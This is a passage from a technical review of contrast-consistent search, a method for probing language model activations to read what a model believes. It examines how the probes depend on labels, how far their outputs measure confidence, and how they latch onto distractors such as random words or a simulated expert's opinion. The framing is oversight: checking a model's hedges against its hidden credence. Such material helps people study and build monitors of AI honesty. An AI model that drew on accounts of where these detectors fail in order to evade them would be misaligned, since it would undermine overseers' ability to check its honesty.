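Burns and colleagues note in a footnote that the models behaved in much the same way when they replaced the absurd answers with correct ones. The prefix may therefore have lowered accuracy because it made the text unusual, not because the models were imitating falsehoods. There is some evidence of imitation, though it looks more like copying the form of the answers than hiding a known truth. Several of the absurd answers were numbers, and numbers became more probable in UnifiedQA's output even when the question was about a film review.

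The result also depended on which part of the model the researchers probed. The figures above come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder, which writes the output, the prefix lowered CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's answers. Burns and colleagues had chosen the encoder because the loss was generally lower there, so the choice needed no labels. Even so, something that disturbs the model's answers can apparently also disturb a probe, especially one placed close to the output.

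### Which end of the direction means "true"

A probe that gives 0.95 to the true half of every pair and 0.05 to the false half has a loss of 0.0025. Reversing the signs of θ and b swaps these values but leaves the loss unchanged. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is the true one, so which group gets the higher values depends on the random starting weights.

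Burns and colleagues resolved this using the test set's labels. They calculated the accuracy for both ways of naming the groups and reported the higher one, so a probe that was 29% accurate as trained would count as 71% accurate. For this reason, Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024) call the approach semi-supervised in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*.

Which end of the probe's scale means "true" is a single yes-or-no fact for a whole dataset, and it takes few labels to establish. If a probe is right 71% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 labeled questions picks the correct end about 99 times in 100. But this works only if the same end means "true" on the labeled questions as on the disputed one. Picking the wrong end would turn the engineer's reading of 0.95 for "the alloy will survive" into 0.05.

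In an appendix, Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. If it has separated true statements from false ones, one of these is true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false. The group the probe assigns this sentence to is therefore the false one. Joining the statements with "or" instead gives a sentence that must be true, which identifies the true group. This works because swapping true and false changes the rule for "and" but not the rule for negation.

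This test can work even with a mediocre probe. Assume again that the probe is right 71% of the time, with independent errors, and that half the statements are true. Two statements that it puts in different groups then have opposite truth values only 59% of the time. Joining them with "and" still gives a false sentence 79% of the time, because the sentence is false unless both statements are true. The group to which the probe assigned most of many such sentences would therefore be the false group, as long as the probe classified compound sentences better than chance.

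Subtracting the means can cause problems for compound sentences, as it can for simple ones. If the researcher used only "and", most of the statements ending in "Yes" would be false, and subtracting their mean would remove much of the difference that the test depends on. Using "and" and "or" equally often would balance the true and false statements.

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang applied this idea in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023) and report that conjunctive logic made CCS fully unsupervised. This shows that labels are unnecessary in principle, but an overseer would also need to know how often the method mistakes the probe's "false" end for its "true" end. The paper also describes CCS as performing poorly on autoregressive models, where a weak probe would make that choice less reliable.

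CCS probes may work poorly on compound sentences. *CCS on Compound Sentences* reports roughly 500 evaluations of these probes. In Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa. Its successor, Llama 3 70B, showed some transfer between the two. If a probe classifies "and" sentences no better than chance, adding more of those sentences to the vote won't help.

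Scoville and colleagues instead began by briefly training each probe to output 1 for the activation for the word "positive" and 0 for the activation for "negative", with no review attached. This starts the probe with high outputs meaning positive, and the later unsupervised training refines it. Their method also replaced the CCS loss and used a more complex probe, but they ran it both with and without labels for choosing which end of the output meant positive, so comparing the two versions shows what the labels contributed.

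On film and product reviews, F1 scores with and without labels differed by at most 0.2 points out of 100 across five models. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that are flagged.) On 16 tasks about spotting legal issues in online posts, Llama-3-8B scored 78.3 with labels and 51.2 without them, even though six solved examples in each prompt gave the version without labels some help. One would expect such a drop if the probe pointed the wrong way on some tasks. The words "positive" and "negative" almost name the property that a review probe should find, while "survives" and "fails" may be much less closely related to whether a prediction about an alloy is true.

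### Other places where labels enter

Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets so that each of the two answers was right half the time, which is when subtracting the means works best. In the toy example, suppose "Yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions. The truth number then averages 0.8 in the "Yes" group and −0.8 in the "No" group. After the subtraction, a true "Yes" statement has a truth number of 0.2 and its false "No" counterpart has −0.2. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, and it would be zero if "Yes" were always right.

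An engineer who collected questions about alloys could not know whether half the answers were "Yes". The same problem affects the models' own answers in the comparison above, because shifting the threshold until each answer comes up half the time makes sense only if the data are balanced.

Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by training CCS on solutions to mathematics problems and varying the share of correct ones from none to all. With only correct solutions, CCS did much worse than with a balanced set, as the arithmetic suggests. With only incorrect solutions, it did about as well or better, which surprised the researchers. Evidently, real activations do not store truth as a single number that the subtraction can remove. The engineer still can't rely on this result, because she wouldn't know which kind of imbalance she had.

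Canavan and colleagues also had to choose a layer, and they used the one where CCS performed best on the ordinary mathematics problems. They set the sign of each label-free probe to whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. Both choices require known answers. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, so the second choice keeps a probe from being penalized for pointing the wrong way. The paper's main findings are about how these methods fail, and the failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this help. A good score obtained with the same help would be weaker evidence of what an overseer could achieve without it.

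Burns and colleagues also used labels in smaller ways. When they tested how few contrast pairs CCS needs, they trained on the phrasing with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which they could identify only from known answers. They had also fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on labeled examples of whether one sentence follows from another, to make zero-shot prompting possible. The Amazon result shows that CCS can work without this fine-tuning, but most of the figures for these two models come from the fine-tuned versions.

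*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that every accuracy figure for CCS also depends on labels. For the alloy, the engineer could judge the result only by the loss.

### The limits that Burns and colleagues set

Burns and colleagues say CCS can work only if the model is capable of evaluating whether a statement is true and actually does so while reading it. Otherwise, its activations won't contain a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They say it is unclear when these conditions hold. A model might be able to forecast corrosion well when prompted to reason step by step, yet not evaluate the claim when it reads "Will this alloy survive fifty years in seawater? Yes". The probe would still return a number, but that number could not be the model's credence in the claim, because the model would not have formed one.

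Burns and colleagues did not test models that were actively lying, because they lacked a suitable set-up at the time. They tested CCS on questions with definite answers, and left it to later work to extend the method to questions without clear-cut answers and to calibrate its probabilities. In 2022, CCS chose between "Yes" and "No", and its accuracy, like a good AUROC, does not show that its probabilities were calibrated.

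## Whether the probe's output measures confidence

Burns and colleagues describe the outputs of contrast-consistent search (CCS) as probabilities. An overseer who uses these outputs to judge whether a model's hedge matches its confidence needs them to behave like probabilities. High accuracy doesn't show that they do, because CCS answers "Yes" whenever the "Yes" half of a contrast pair gets a higher output than the "No" half. Outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore give the same answer as 0.99 and 0.01.

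### The cost of a correct 0.5

If the model has no idea whether the alloy will survive, a probe that reported this accurately would output 0.5 for both answers and have a loss of 0.25, the highest possible for two outputs that sum to 1. The confidence loss therefore penalises the probe for reporting uncertainty even when the model is uncertain. Without that term, a probe that has found nothing could reach the minimum loss by always outputting 0.5.

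The penalty also applies to milder doubt. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in its preferred answer on half the questions in a set and 0.55 on the rest. A probe that reported these credences exactly would have a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025 on the first half and 0.45² = 0.2025 on the second, for a mean of about 0.103.

A probe can lower this loss by pushing its outputs closer to 0 or 1. Its weighted sum, θ · φ + b, equals the log-odds of its output, log(p/(1 − p)), so multiplying θ and b by three triples the log-odds of every output.

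| Log-odds multiplied by | Output where the credence is 0.95 | Output where the credence is 0.55 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.103 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.65 | 0.063 |
| 10 | Above 0.9999 | 0.88 | 0.007 |
| 30 | Above 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.000003 |

The accurate probe has the worst score in the table. Most of the improvement comes from the doubtful questions, because a small change in log-odds affects the loss about 47 times as much when the probe's output is 0.55 as when it is 0.95.

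A probe can reach an even lower loss without tracking credence. For example, it could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its outputs would be certain and consistent, so its loss would be 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss in this way however the questions are sorted into two groups.

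Any loss that depends only on the two outputs faces the same dilemma, whatever penalty it uses. It assigns some value to each consistent pair, such as 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.95 and 0.05. If all these values are equal, a probe that always outputs 0.5 does as well as one that reports the model's credences. If they differ, some credences receive a higher loss than others, and a probe can improve its score by misreporting them. A supervised probe avoids this because its labels identify wrong answers, which label-free training cannot do. Its loss is higher when it gives 0.95 to a false statement than when it gives 0.55, so exaggeration eventually worsens its score.

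### The downward bias

Another flaw in the confidence loss, which is easier to fix, is that outputs near 0 reduce it but outputs near 1 do not. As Fabien Roger noted in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, this makes 0.4 the best constant output, although there is no reason to prefer it to 0.6.

The bias affects ordinary pairs too. Outputs of 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" give a final reading of 0.85, and so do outputs of 0.9 and 0.2. Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, but the first pair has a loss of 0.02 and the second a loss of 0.05.

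Farquhar and colleagues correct this with a symmetric confidence loss, which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike:

L_confidence = (min{p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻})²

Both pairs now have a loss of 0.02, and a constant probe has the same loss at 0.4 and 0.6. But when two outputs sum to 1, the symmetric loss equals the original loss. A correct output of 0.5 therefore still has a loss of 0.25, and all the losses in the table above stay the same.

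### Why the loss does not fix the scale

The exaggeration in the table can always be taken further. If a probe gives log-odds z⁺ and z⁻ to the two halves of a pair, multiplying its weights and constant by k changes its outputs to σ(kz⁺) and σ(kz⁻). As k grows, each output approaches 1 if its log-odds are positive and 0 if they are negative.

| Signs of the two log-odds | Outputs approach | Original loss approaches | Symmetric loss approaches |
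|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both positive | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both negative | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for the loss implies that no finite scale k is best if a probe gives opposite signs to the two halves of every training pair. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. As k grows, the loss may rise at first if one half's log-odds are much closer to zero than the other's, but it eventually approaches 0. A probe with thousands of weights and only a few hundred training pairs can usually give opposite signs to the two halves of every pair.

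Otherwise, the scale is limited because pairs whose log-odds have the same sign add more to the loss as k grows, and because training ends after a finite number of steps. The first limit may be related to doubt, since a pair could easily have two small log-odds of the same sign when the model favors neither statement. But the same k applies to every question, and training doesn't choose the value at which 70% of the statements the probe scores at 0.7 are true.

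The second limit depends entirely on the researcher's settings. Burns and colleagues used an optimiser that by default shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. Farquhar and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the data without weight decay. Roger found that removing weight decay from the original method made the loss on new questions much worse but lowered accuracy only somewhat. The language model and its credences were the same with and without weight decay.

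An output of 0.52 has log-odds of 0.08, and an output of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, about 37 times as large. If the two halves of the alloy pair have exactly opposite log-odds, multiplying the probe's weights and constant by 37 changes the engineer's reading from 0.52, which supports the hedge, to 0.95, which contradicts it, without changing the probe's answer to any question.

Training can remove even complete doubt from the probe's outputs, because it changes the probe's direction as well as k, and the confidence loss is lower for any direction that separates the halves of undecided pairs. If only k changed, a pair whose halves both had log-odds of exactly zero would keep outputs of 0.5, however large k became.

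Suppose the model has a credence of 0.95 in its preferred answer to half the questions and exactly 0.5 in each answer to the rest. A probe that outputs these credences has a mean loss of 0.126. Suppose also that the activations encode which answer the questioner seems to hope for, and that this matches the model's preferred answer half the time. If the probe adds 1 to the log-odds of the hoped-for answer and subtracts 1 from those of the other, the mean loss falls to 0.040. But the probe now gives the hoped-for answer 0.73 on questions where the model's credence is 0.5. Multiplying the log-odds by a constant cannot correct this, because the only constant that returns these outputs to 0.5 is zero, which makes every output 0.5.

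The model's credence also doesn't determine the zero point of the scale. CCS subtracts each group's mean activation, so the log-odds of the "Yes" statements and of the "No" statements both average b. The difference z⁺ − z⁻ therefore averages zero across the set, even if the model has high credence in "Yes" for nearly every question.

### Confident outputs and accurate answers

Burns and colleagues illustrated CCS with the probabilities it learned for UnifiedQA on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. Most were close to 0 or 1, but the probe had trained on these questions. When Roger repeated the experiment with new questions, many of the readings fell around 0.5. The probe often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, and an overseer who saw only the averaged reading would have mistaken these contradictory answers for uncertainty.

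Roger also found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. Accuracy remained high because the probe usually gave a higher output to the right half of a pair than to the wrong half, even when one of the two outputs was far off.

Burns replied in a comment on the post that he didn't think the distinction between training and test questions was essential, because the method uses no labels and he wants to find a direction that gives correct predictions. This is a reasonable defence of the method's accuracy, since the engineer can include the alloy question in the training set without knowing the answer. But the defence doesn't extend to confidence, because training lowers the loss by pushing the two alloy outputs apart. If the probe then output 0.95, part of that confidence would come from the training.

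In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry and colleagues trained two ordinary CCS probes on yes-or-no questions about short passages, one using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder and the other using activations from its decoder. The encoder probe's outputs looked much more confident, while the decoder probe's clustered around 0.5. Yet the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time and the decoder probe 97.8%.

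An overseer without labels who trusted the more confident probe would have chosen the one that was barely better than guessing. A supervised probe reached 88.8% on the encoder activations, so they did contain the answers, but the encoder CCS probe's confidence was apparently about something else. Fry and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop interpreting CCS outputs as probabilities.

In a separate experiment, they replaced the CCS loss with one that contains no probabilities:

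L = (λ − 1)σ_d² + λσ_m²

Here σ_d² is the mean squared distance between the two halves of a pair along the probe's direction, and σ_m² is the mean squared sum of their positions, which grows as their midpoint moves away from zero. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between keeping the halves far apart and keeping their midpoint near zero. Fry and colleagues fixed the length of θ at 1, so the probe learned only a direction.

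This loss gave a mean accuracy of 75.6% across five datasets and four sets of activations, compared with 71.1% for CCS. Accuracy rose by ten points for DeBERTa but fell slightly for the UnifiedQA decoder. Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, so this isn't a fair comparison between label-free methods.

They also looked for the λ that made the new loss match CCS most closely, and it was always at least 0.9. CCS therefore seems to put most weight on keeping midpoints near zero. This is necessary because the sigmoid function gives both halves nearly the same probability when they lie far from zero on the same side. But the midpoint doesn't affect whether the probe answers "Yes" or "No", which depends only on the difference between the halves. Treating the outputs as probabilities may therefore make CCS less accurate, as well as giving a misleading impression of confidence.

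### Mixing mathematics with politics

These experiments used questions with definite answers, where a confident output is at least sometimes appropriate. An overseer also needs to know what a probe outputs when it should not be confident. Canavan and colleagues tested this in the experiment that mixed mathematics with political statements.

The mathematics examples were correct and incorrect solutions that language models had written to school-level word problems. The political claims came from a collection of typically liberal and conservative statements. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write a question for each one, such as "How should the right to bear arms be treated under the law?", and remove any claim that was objectively right or wrong. An ideal method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to all the political claims.

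They used Llama 3.1 70B, which had to judge each claim without reasoning step by step. A probe's score was the difference between the two halves of a contrast pair along its direction, which is z⁺ − z⁻ in the notation above. The researchers did not convert it to a probability. They measured how well each method ranked the mathematics solutions by AUROC, and how its confidence on mathematics compared with its confidence on politics by a quantity they call relative confidence:

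relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G stands for the mathematics scores and P for the political scores. Var is their variance, a measure of spread, and μ is their mean. The denominator is the variance of a mixture drawn equally from both groups, so the formula gives the share of the total spread that comes from within the mathematics. Some invented scores show how it behaves:

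| Case | Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Half 3, half −3 | All 0 | 100% |
| Slight confidence on politics | Half 3, half −3 | Half 1, half −1 | 90% |
| Equal confidence | Half 3, half −3 | Half 3, half −3 | 50% |
| Sorted by subject | Half 4, half 2 | Half −2, half −4 | 5% |

Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but relative confidence was below 60% for every label-free method and every method trained on labels from easier questions. If the political and mathematics scores had the same mean, a relative confidence of 60% would imply that the political scores were spread 82% as widely as the mathematics scores.

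The methods failed in different ways. CCS separated the examples by their source, as the last row of the table shows. Another method had the model label some examples, then put those labels into its next prompt as solved examples, and repeated this several times. This method ranked the mathematics examples well but was overconfident on politics. The researchers' summary of the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

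For comparison, Canavan and colleagues built two versions that could use labels, which they call ceilings. One was a supervised probe trained to output 0.5 for political claims and the right values for mathematics. The other was a prompt with solved examples that labelled the political claims "indeterminate". The researchers present the supervised probe's scores as an example of good performance, so a linear probe on these activations can keep political claims near 0.5. However, it could do this by recognising political language, without detecting any doubt in the model.

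Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is unrealistic. School mathematics and political opinion look so different that some methods sorted the examples by source. That would be harder if the answerable and unanswerable questions were all about one subject, such as alloys. The researchers also did not test methods that fine-tune the model.

A model can be sure about a claim that has no objective answer. If Llama represents liberal statements as true, a confident score for them correctly reflects its view, so the experiment doesn't prove that the probes mismeasured the model's credence. But it does show that it is risky for an overseer to infer from a confident score that a question has an answer the model could know. The alloy question falls between the two groups, since it has a factual answer that the model may have no way of working out.

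### Ranking instead of probabilities

A defender of CCS could use the scores only to rank answers, not as probabilities. An engineer with a hundred hedged answers and time to investigate ten could pick the ten with the most extreme scores, without knowing whether 0.95 is the right probability for any of them. If she later needed probabilities, she could rescale the scores.

Ranking questions by confidence would avoid part of the problem, because multiplying θ and b by a positive constant doesn't change the order of the differences z⁺ − z⁻. But it can change the order of the averaged readings that Burns and colleagues use. If one question has log-odds of 4 and −0.5 and another has 2 and −2, their averaged readings are 0.80 and 0.88, so the second looks more certain. Dividing all the log-odds by ten changes the readings to 0.556 and 0.550, so the first looks more certain. An engineer who wanted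 a ranking would therefore have to use the differences, as Canavan and colleagues did.

Rescaling the scores requires labels, as it did when Kumaran and colleagues rescaled GPT-4o's token probabilities. A few labels might be enough for a rough estimate of a single multiplier, but they would have to come from questions that people can answer, and a multiplier that fits those questions could be wrong for the alloy.

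The mathematics and politics experiment also counts against relying on rank. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change relative confidence, so scale does not explain the low figures. If the mathematics and political scores had the same distribution, about half of the most extreme tenth would be political claims. The engineer's ten most promising hedges could likewise include several where the model was right to hedge.

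Rescaling could not separate these cases, because it turns equal scores into equal probabilities. If a correct solution and a political opinion both score 3, they will get the same probability, whether that is 0.95 or 0.6. The engineer would need a different conversion for each kind of question. To find the conversion for fifty-year forecasts about alloys, she would need a set of such forecasts with known outcomes.

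## Why a consistent feature need not be the truth

If a probe has found some property other than truth, rescaling its output cannot turn it into the model's confidence in a claim. Burns and colleagues designed CCS on the assumption that few features inside a language model behave as truth does. If that is right, a probe with a low loss on hundreds of questions has probably found what the model takes to be true. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind challenged this assumption with two proofs about the CCS loss and a series of experiments.

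### Two proofs about the loss

The first proof generalises the earlier example of a probe that sorts questions by whether their number of letters is even. Let h be that feature, or any other that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and take a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" half of each contrast pair and 1 − h for the "No" half, so p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Putting these into the formulas gives:

- Consistency loss: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
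- Confidence loss: (min{h, 1 − h})² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
- Final reading: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The probe has the lowest possible loss, and it outputs "Yes" exactly when h is 1. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort a thousand questions into two groups, and the correct one has no lower loss than the others.

A real probe's outputs never quite reach 0 or 1, so the second proof covers probes with any outputs. Take a trained probe and any other set of answers to the same questions. Wherever the probe already gives the desired answer, leave its outputs alone. Wherever it doesn't, replace each output p with 1 − p. For one question, the change looks like this:

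| | Original probe | Altered probe |
|---|---|---|
| p⁺ and p⁻ | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.9 |
| Consistency loss | (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 |
| Symmetric confidence loss | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| Final reading | 0.85 | 0.15 |

The loss stays the same for any pair of outputs. The consistency loss is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and the replacement only changes the sign of this sum. The symmetric confidence loss depends on the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and the replacement only changes the order of these four numbers. (The proof needs the symmetric version because the original loss favours outputs near 0.)

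Suppose the engineer's probe gives 0.95 to "the alloy will survive". The second proof shows that another probe has the same loss and gives the same answer to every other question, but gives 0.05 to the alloy. Both readings are equally far from 0.5, so she can't use either the loss or the apparent confidence to decide which probe to believe.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their proofs show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so it may be unable to express these functions. Even if it can, training may not find them. Which feature a probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that nobody has given a good reason to expect these factors to favour knowledge.

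With thousands of weights and only a few hundred training pairs, even a linear probe can usually sort the training questions in almost any way. Most of these probes would have memorised the training questions and would do no better than chance on new ones. But the engineer would include the alloy question in the training set, as Burns suggested, so some choice of weights would probably produce either answer. Only experiments can show which features CCS tends to find.

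### Random words at the end of a film review

Farquhar and colleagues used three models: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters; T5-11B, which was also used in the 2022 paper; and FLAN-T5, a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. In the main experiment, they gave Chinchilla two versions of each film review, one followed by a sentence calling it "positive" and the other by a sentence calling it "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest, using the same word in both versions of a review.

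They trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also tried two standard methods that ignore consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which divides the data into clusters. Without the extra words, all three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. The other CCS probes did not, so what a probe found depended on its random starting weights.

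It may seem that a probe that detects "Banana" should have a high loss, because the word is the same in both halves of a pair and the probe would give both the same output. The probe must therefore respond to a combination of the random word and the label. In a toy version, the word is 1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana", and the label is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative":

| Text ends with | Word | Label | Word × label |
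|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Shed" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "negative. Shed" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| "positive. Banana" | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting the mean of each group removes the label but not the product of label and word, because that product averages zero among the "positive" texts and among the "negative" texts. The product also has opposite values in the two halves of each pair, as CCS requires. A probe that detects it will classify every "Shed" review as positive and every "Banana" review as negative. A linear probe can do this only if the activations contain a direction for the product, so the result implies that Chinchilla's activations did.

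Truth is also a product of this kind in this task. If a review's sentiment and the label in the statement are each coded as 1 or −1, the statement is true when their product is 1 and false when it is −1. Removing all such products would therefore not solve the problem, because it would also remove truth.

The effect of the random words varied across tasks and models. Results were similar for Chinchilla on yes-or-no questions about a passage, though accuracy was low there even without the random words. When the task was to name the topic of a text, PCA and k-means still found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the random word. FLAN-T5 was less affected than the other models, although some of its CCS probes also learned the random words. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports that random words reduced CCS to about 50% accuracy in Mistral-7B,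 and that normalising the activations differently raised it to about 77%.

### Alice's opinion

Real questions include somebody's opinion more often than they end in "Banana". In their next experiment, Farquhar and colleagues introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they added a statement, chosen at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. The text then asked "What do you think?" and continued with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

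In Chinchilla, the CCS probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment, and this time the starting weights made little difference. PCA and k-means behaved the same way. The sentiment was still present in the activations, which formed two large clusters by Alice's opinion and smaller clusters by sentiment within each. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. FLAN-T5 needed about five mentions, including added sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive."

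Farquhar and colleagues warn that the probes may have detected repeated words rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs, since both explanations fit the results equally well. When Alice thinks a review is positive, the text repeats her word if it ends in "positive" but not if it ends in "negative". A probe that detects only whether the words match would predict Alice's opinion perfectly, even if the model had no representation of Alice. Having her call a film "a waste of two hours" would be a better test, because the probe would have no word to match.

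The prompt's wording also makes the experiment weaker evidence that CCS missed what the model took to be true. If everyone copies Alice, and Alice thinks a review is negative, then "I think it is negative" is probably true of whoever is speaking, even if the review is positive. A probe whose output matches Alice's opinion may therefore be right about what the speaker thinks, though that doesn't help an overseer who wanted to know about the review.

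### A failure on one topic only

In a third experiment, the probe had no stated opinion to match. The model read short encyclopedia texts and chose between two topics for each, such as "Album" and "Building". The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice gave the right topic for an album but the wrong topic for two companies, and it explained that she was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company". Half of the test texts were about companies and half about thirteen other topics, and the prompt did not include Alice's answer for any of them.

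On the company texts, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer. They did relatively well on the other topics, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. PCA and k-means usually gave the correct topic for company texts as well as for the others. FLAN-T5's probes were accurate throughout. T5-11B's probes had mostly learned to distinguish companies from the other topics, whether or not Alice was an anti-capitalist.

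This failure is worse for an overseer than the previous ones because it is harder to notice. If she had tested one of these probes on questions about albums, animals and buildings, it would have looked reliable.

The experiment is limited evidence about simulated beliefs, because Alice recognises companies and deliberately gives the wrong answer. The probes therefore predicted her statements rather than her beliefs. Each prompt also ended with a statement about what "Alice says", so a probe that predicted her answer was arguably right about that statement.

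### An instruction to withhold comment

The fourth experiment compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, with no distracting feature added. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The default prompt contained a question, an answer and a request to judge whether the answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt began with instructions to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as ones given to a Professor Smith.

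In Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods were inaccurate with the default prompt and did better with the other two. The gain was largest for PCA and k-means. The prompts' effects were less systematic in FLAN-T5, and T5-11B accuracy was mostly at chance with every prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge should not depend on such details, and that nobody can say in advance which prompt best reveals what a model knows. They could identify the better prompts only because TruthfulQA has known answers.

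One might object that asking for a literal reading changes the question. "Seven years of bad luck" is a fair answer to "What happens if you break a mirror?" if the question is about superstition, but false if it is about the world. A model that distinguished these readings would represent the answer differently under the two prompts.

This experiment comes closest to testing hedging, because two of the prompts included an instruction to withhold doubtful answers. But those prompts also included instructions to read literally and avoid myths, so we can't tell whether the instruction to withhold answers had any effect of its own.

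### A low loss without the truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS probes failed to find truth even without added distractors. They used LLaMA 30B's activations on plain factual statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Like Burns and colleagues, they normalized the activations for each group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. About half the statements in each group were true, so a good probe's output would have averaged about 0.5 for both.

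| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

All three losses are far below 0.20, the loss of a probe that gives the same output to everything. Yet the probes were barely better than guessing, though an engineer who could see only the loss would have judged them excellent. In two of the layers, the probes had learned to detect negation, and in the third they had reached a low loss in some other way unrelated to truth.

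The result probably came partly from using a small neural network, with a hidden layer of 100 units, instead of a linear probe. Subtracting the means gives a linear probe's log-odds the same average for plain and negated training statements, so it could hardly assign a probability of 0.99 to nearly all of one group and 0.01 to nearly all of the other. A hidden layer removes this restriction. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings and report similar outcomes.

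They also argue that a better normalisation would not solve the underlying problem, because many properties are as coherent as truth. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1.

Whether a property can pass for truth under CCS depends on how the probe applies it. Suppose the alloy will survive but most people think it won't. A probe that tests for "true and commonly believed" would give 0 to "Yes", which is true but unpopular, and 0 to "No", which is popular but false. CCS would penalise this heavily, and the probe could avoid the penalty only by applying a different test to each half of the pair. A probe that tests for "believed by most people" would give 0 to "Yes" and 1 to "No", for a loss of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann mention both properties, but majority belief is harder for a consistency test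 to rule out.

### Less artificial distractions

Farquhar and colleagues inserted crude features. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods with cues that could plausibly occur in real data. They showed Llama 3.1 8B, a model without instruction training, two solutions to a mathematics problem, one correct and one incorrect, along with the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. They added one of three cues to each prompt. In one, a professor named one solution's answer. In the other two, one solution had extra punctuation or was written in the past or future tense. The researchers chose the favoured or altered solution at random, so the cues gave no information about which solution was correct.

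The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when extra punctuation was added, and within 2 when the tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion was the most salient cue, so unsupervised methods were more likely to find it instead of truth. This is plausible, but they inferred salience from how much each cue lowered accuracy, so they would need an independent measure of salience to explain the drop.

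A drop in accuracy also need not mean that a probe has failed to find the model's credence. A professor's opinion is normally good evidence. Suppose a model gives the first solution a 60% probability and treats professors as right nine times in ten. If the professor backs the second solution, the model should lower its credence in the first to about 14%. A probe that output 0.14 would then be reporting the model's credence correctly, even if the first solution was right, because the model had no evidence that the researchers had chosen the professor's answer at random. The argument is weaker for Alice, because a model that can easily recognise a glowing review should give her opinion little weight. It doesn't apply to punctuation, which is no evidence about arithmetic.

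Two other tests used features that were already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking website. Canavan and colleagues gave each statement two labels, one for whether it was accurate and one for whether it was left-wing, and made sure the labels were uncorrelated. When they asked the model whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political label better than the accuracy label. When they asked whether the statement was factually correct, this was still true of every method except a group of probes that combined many PCA directions.

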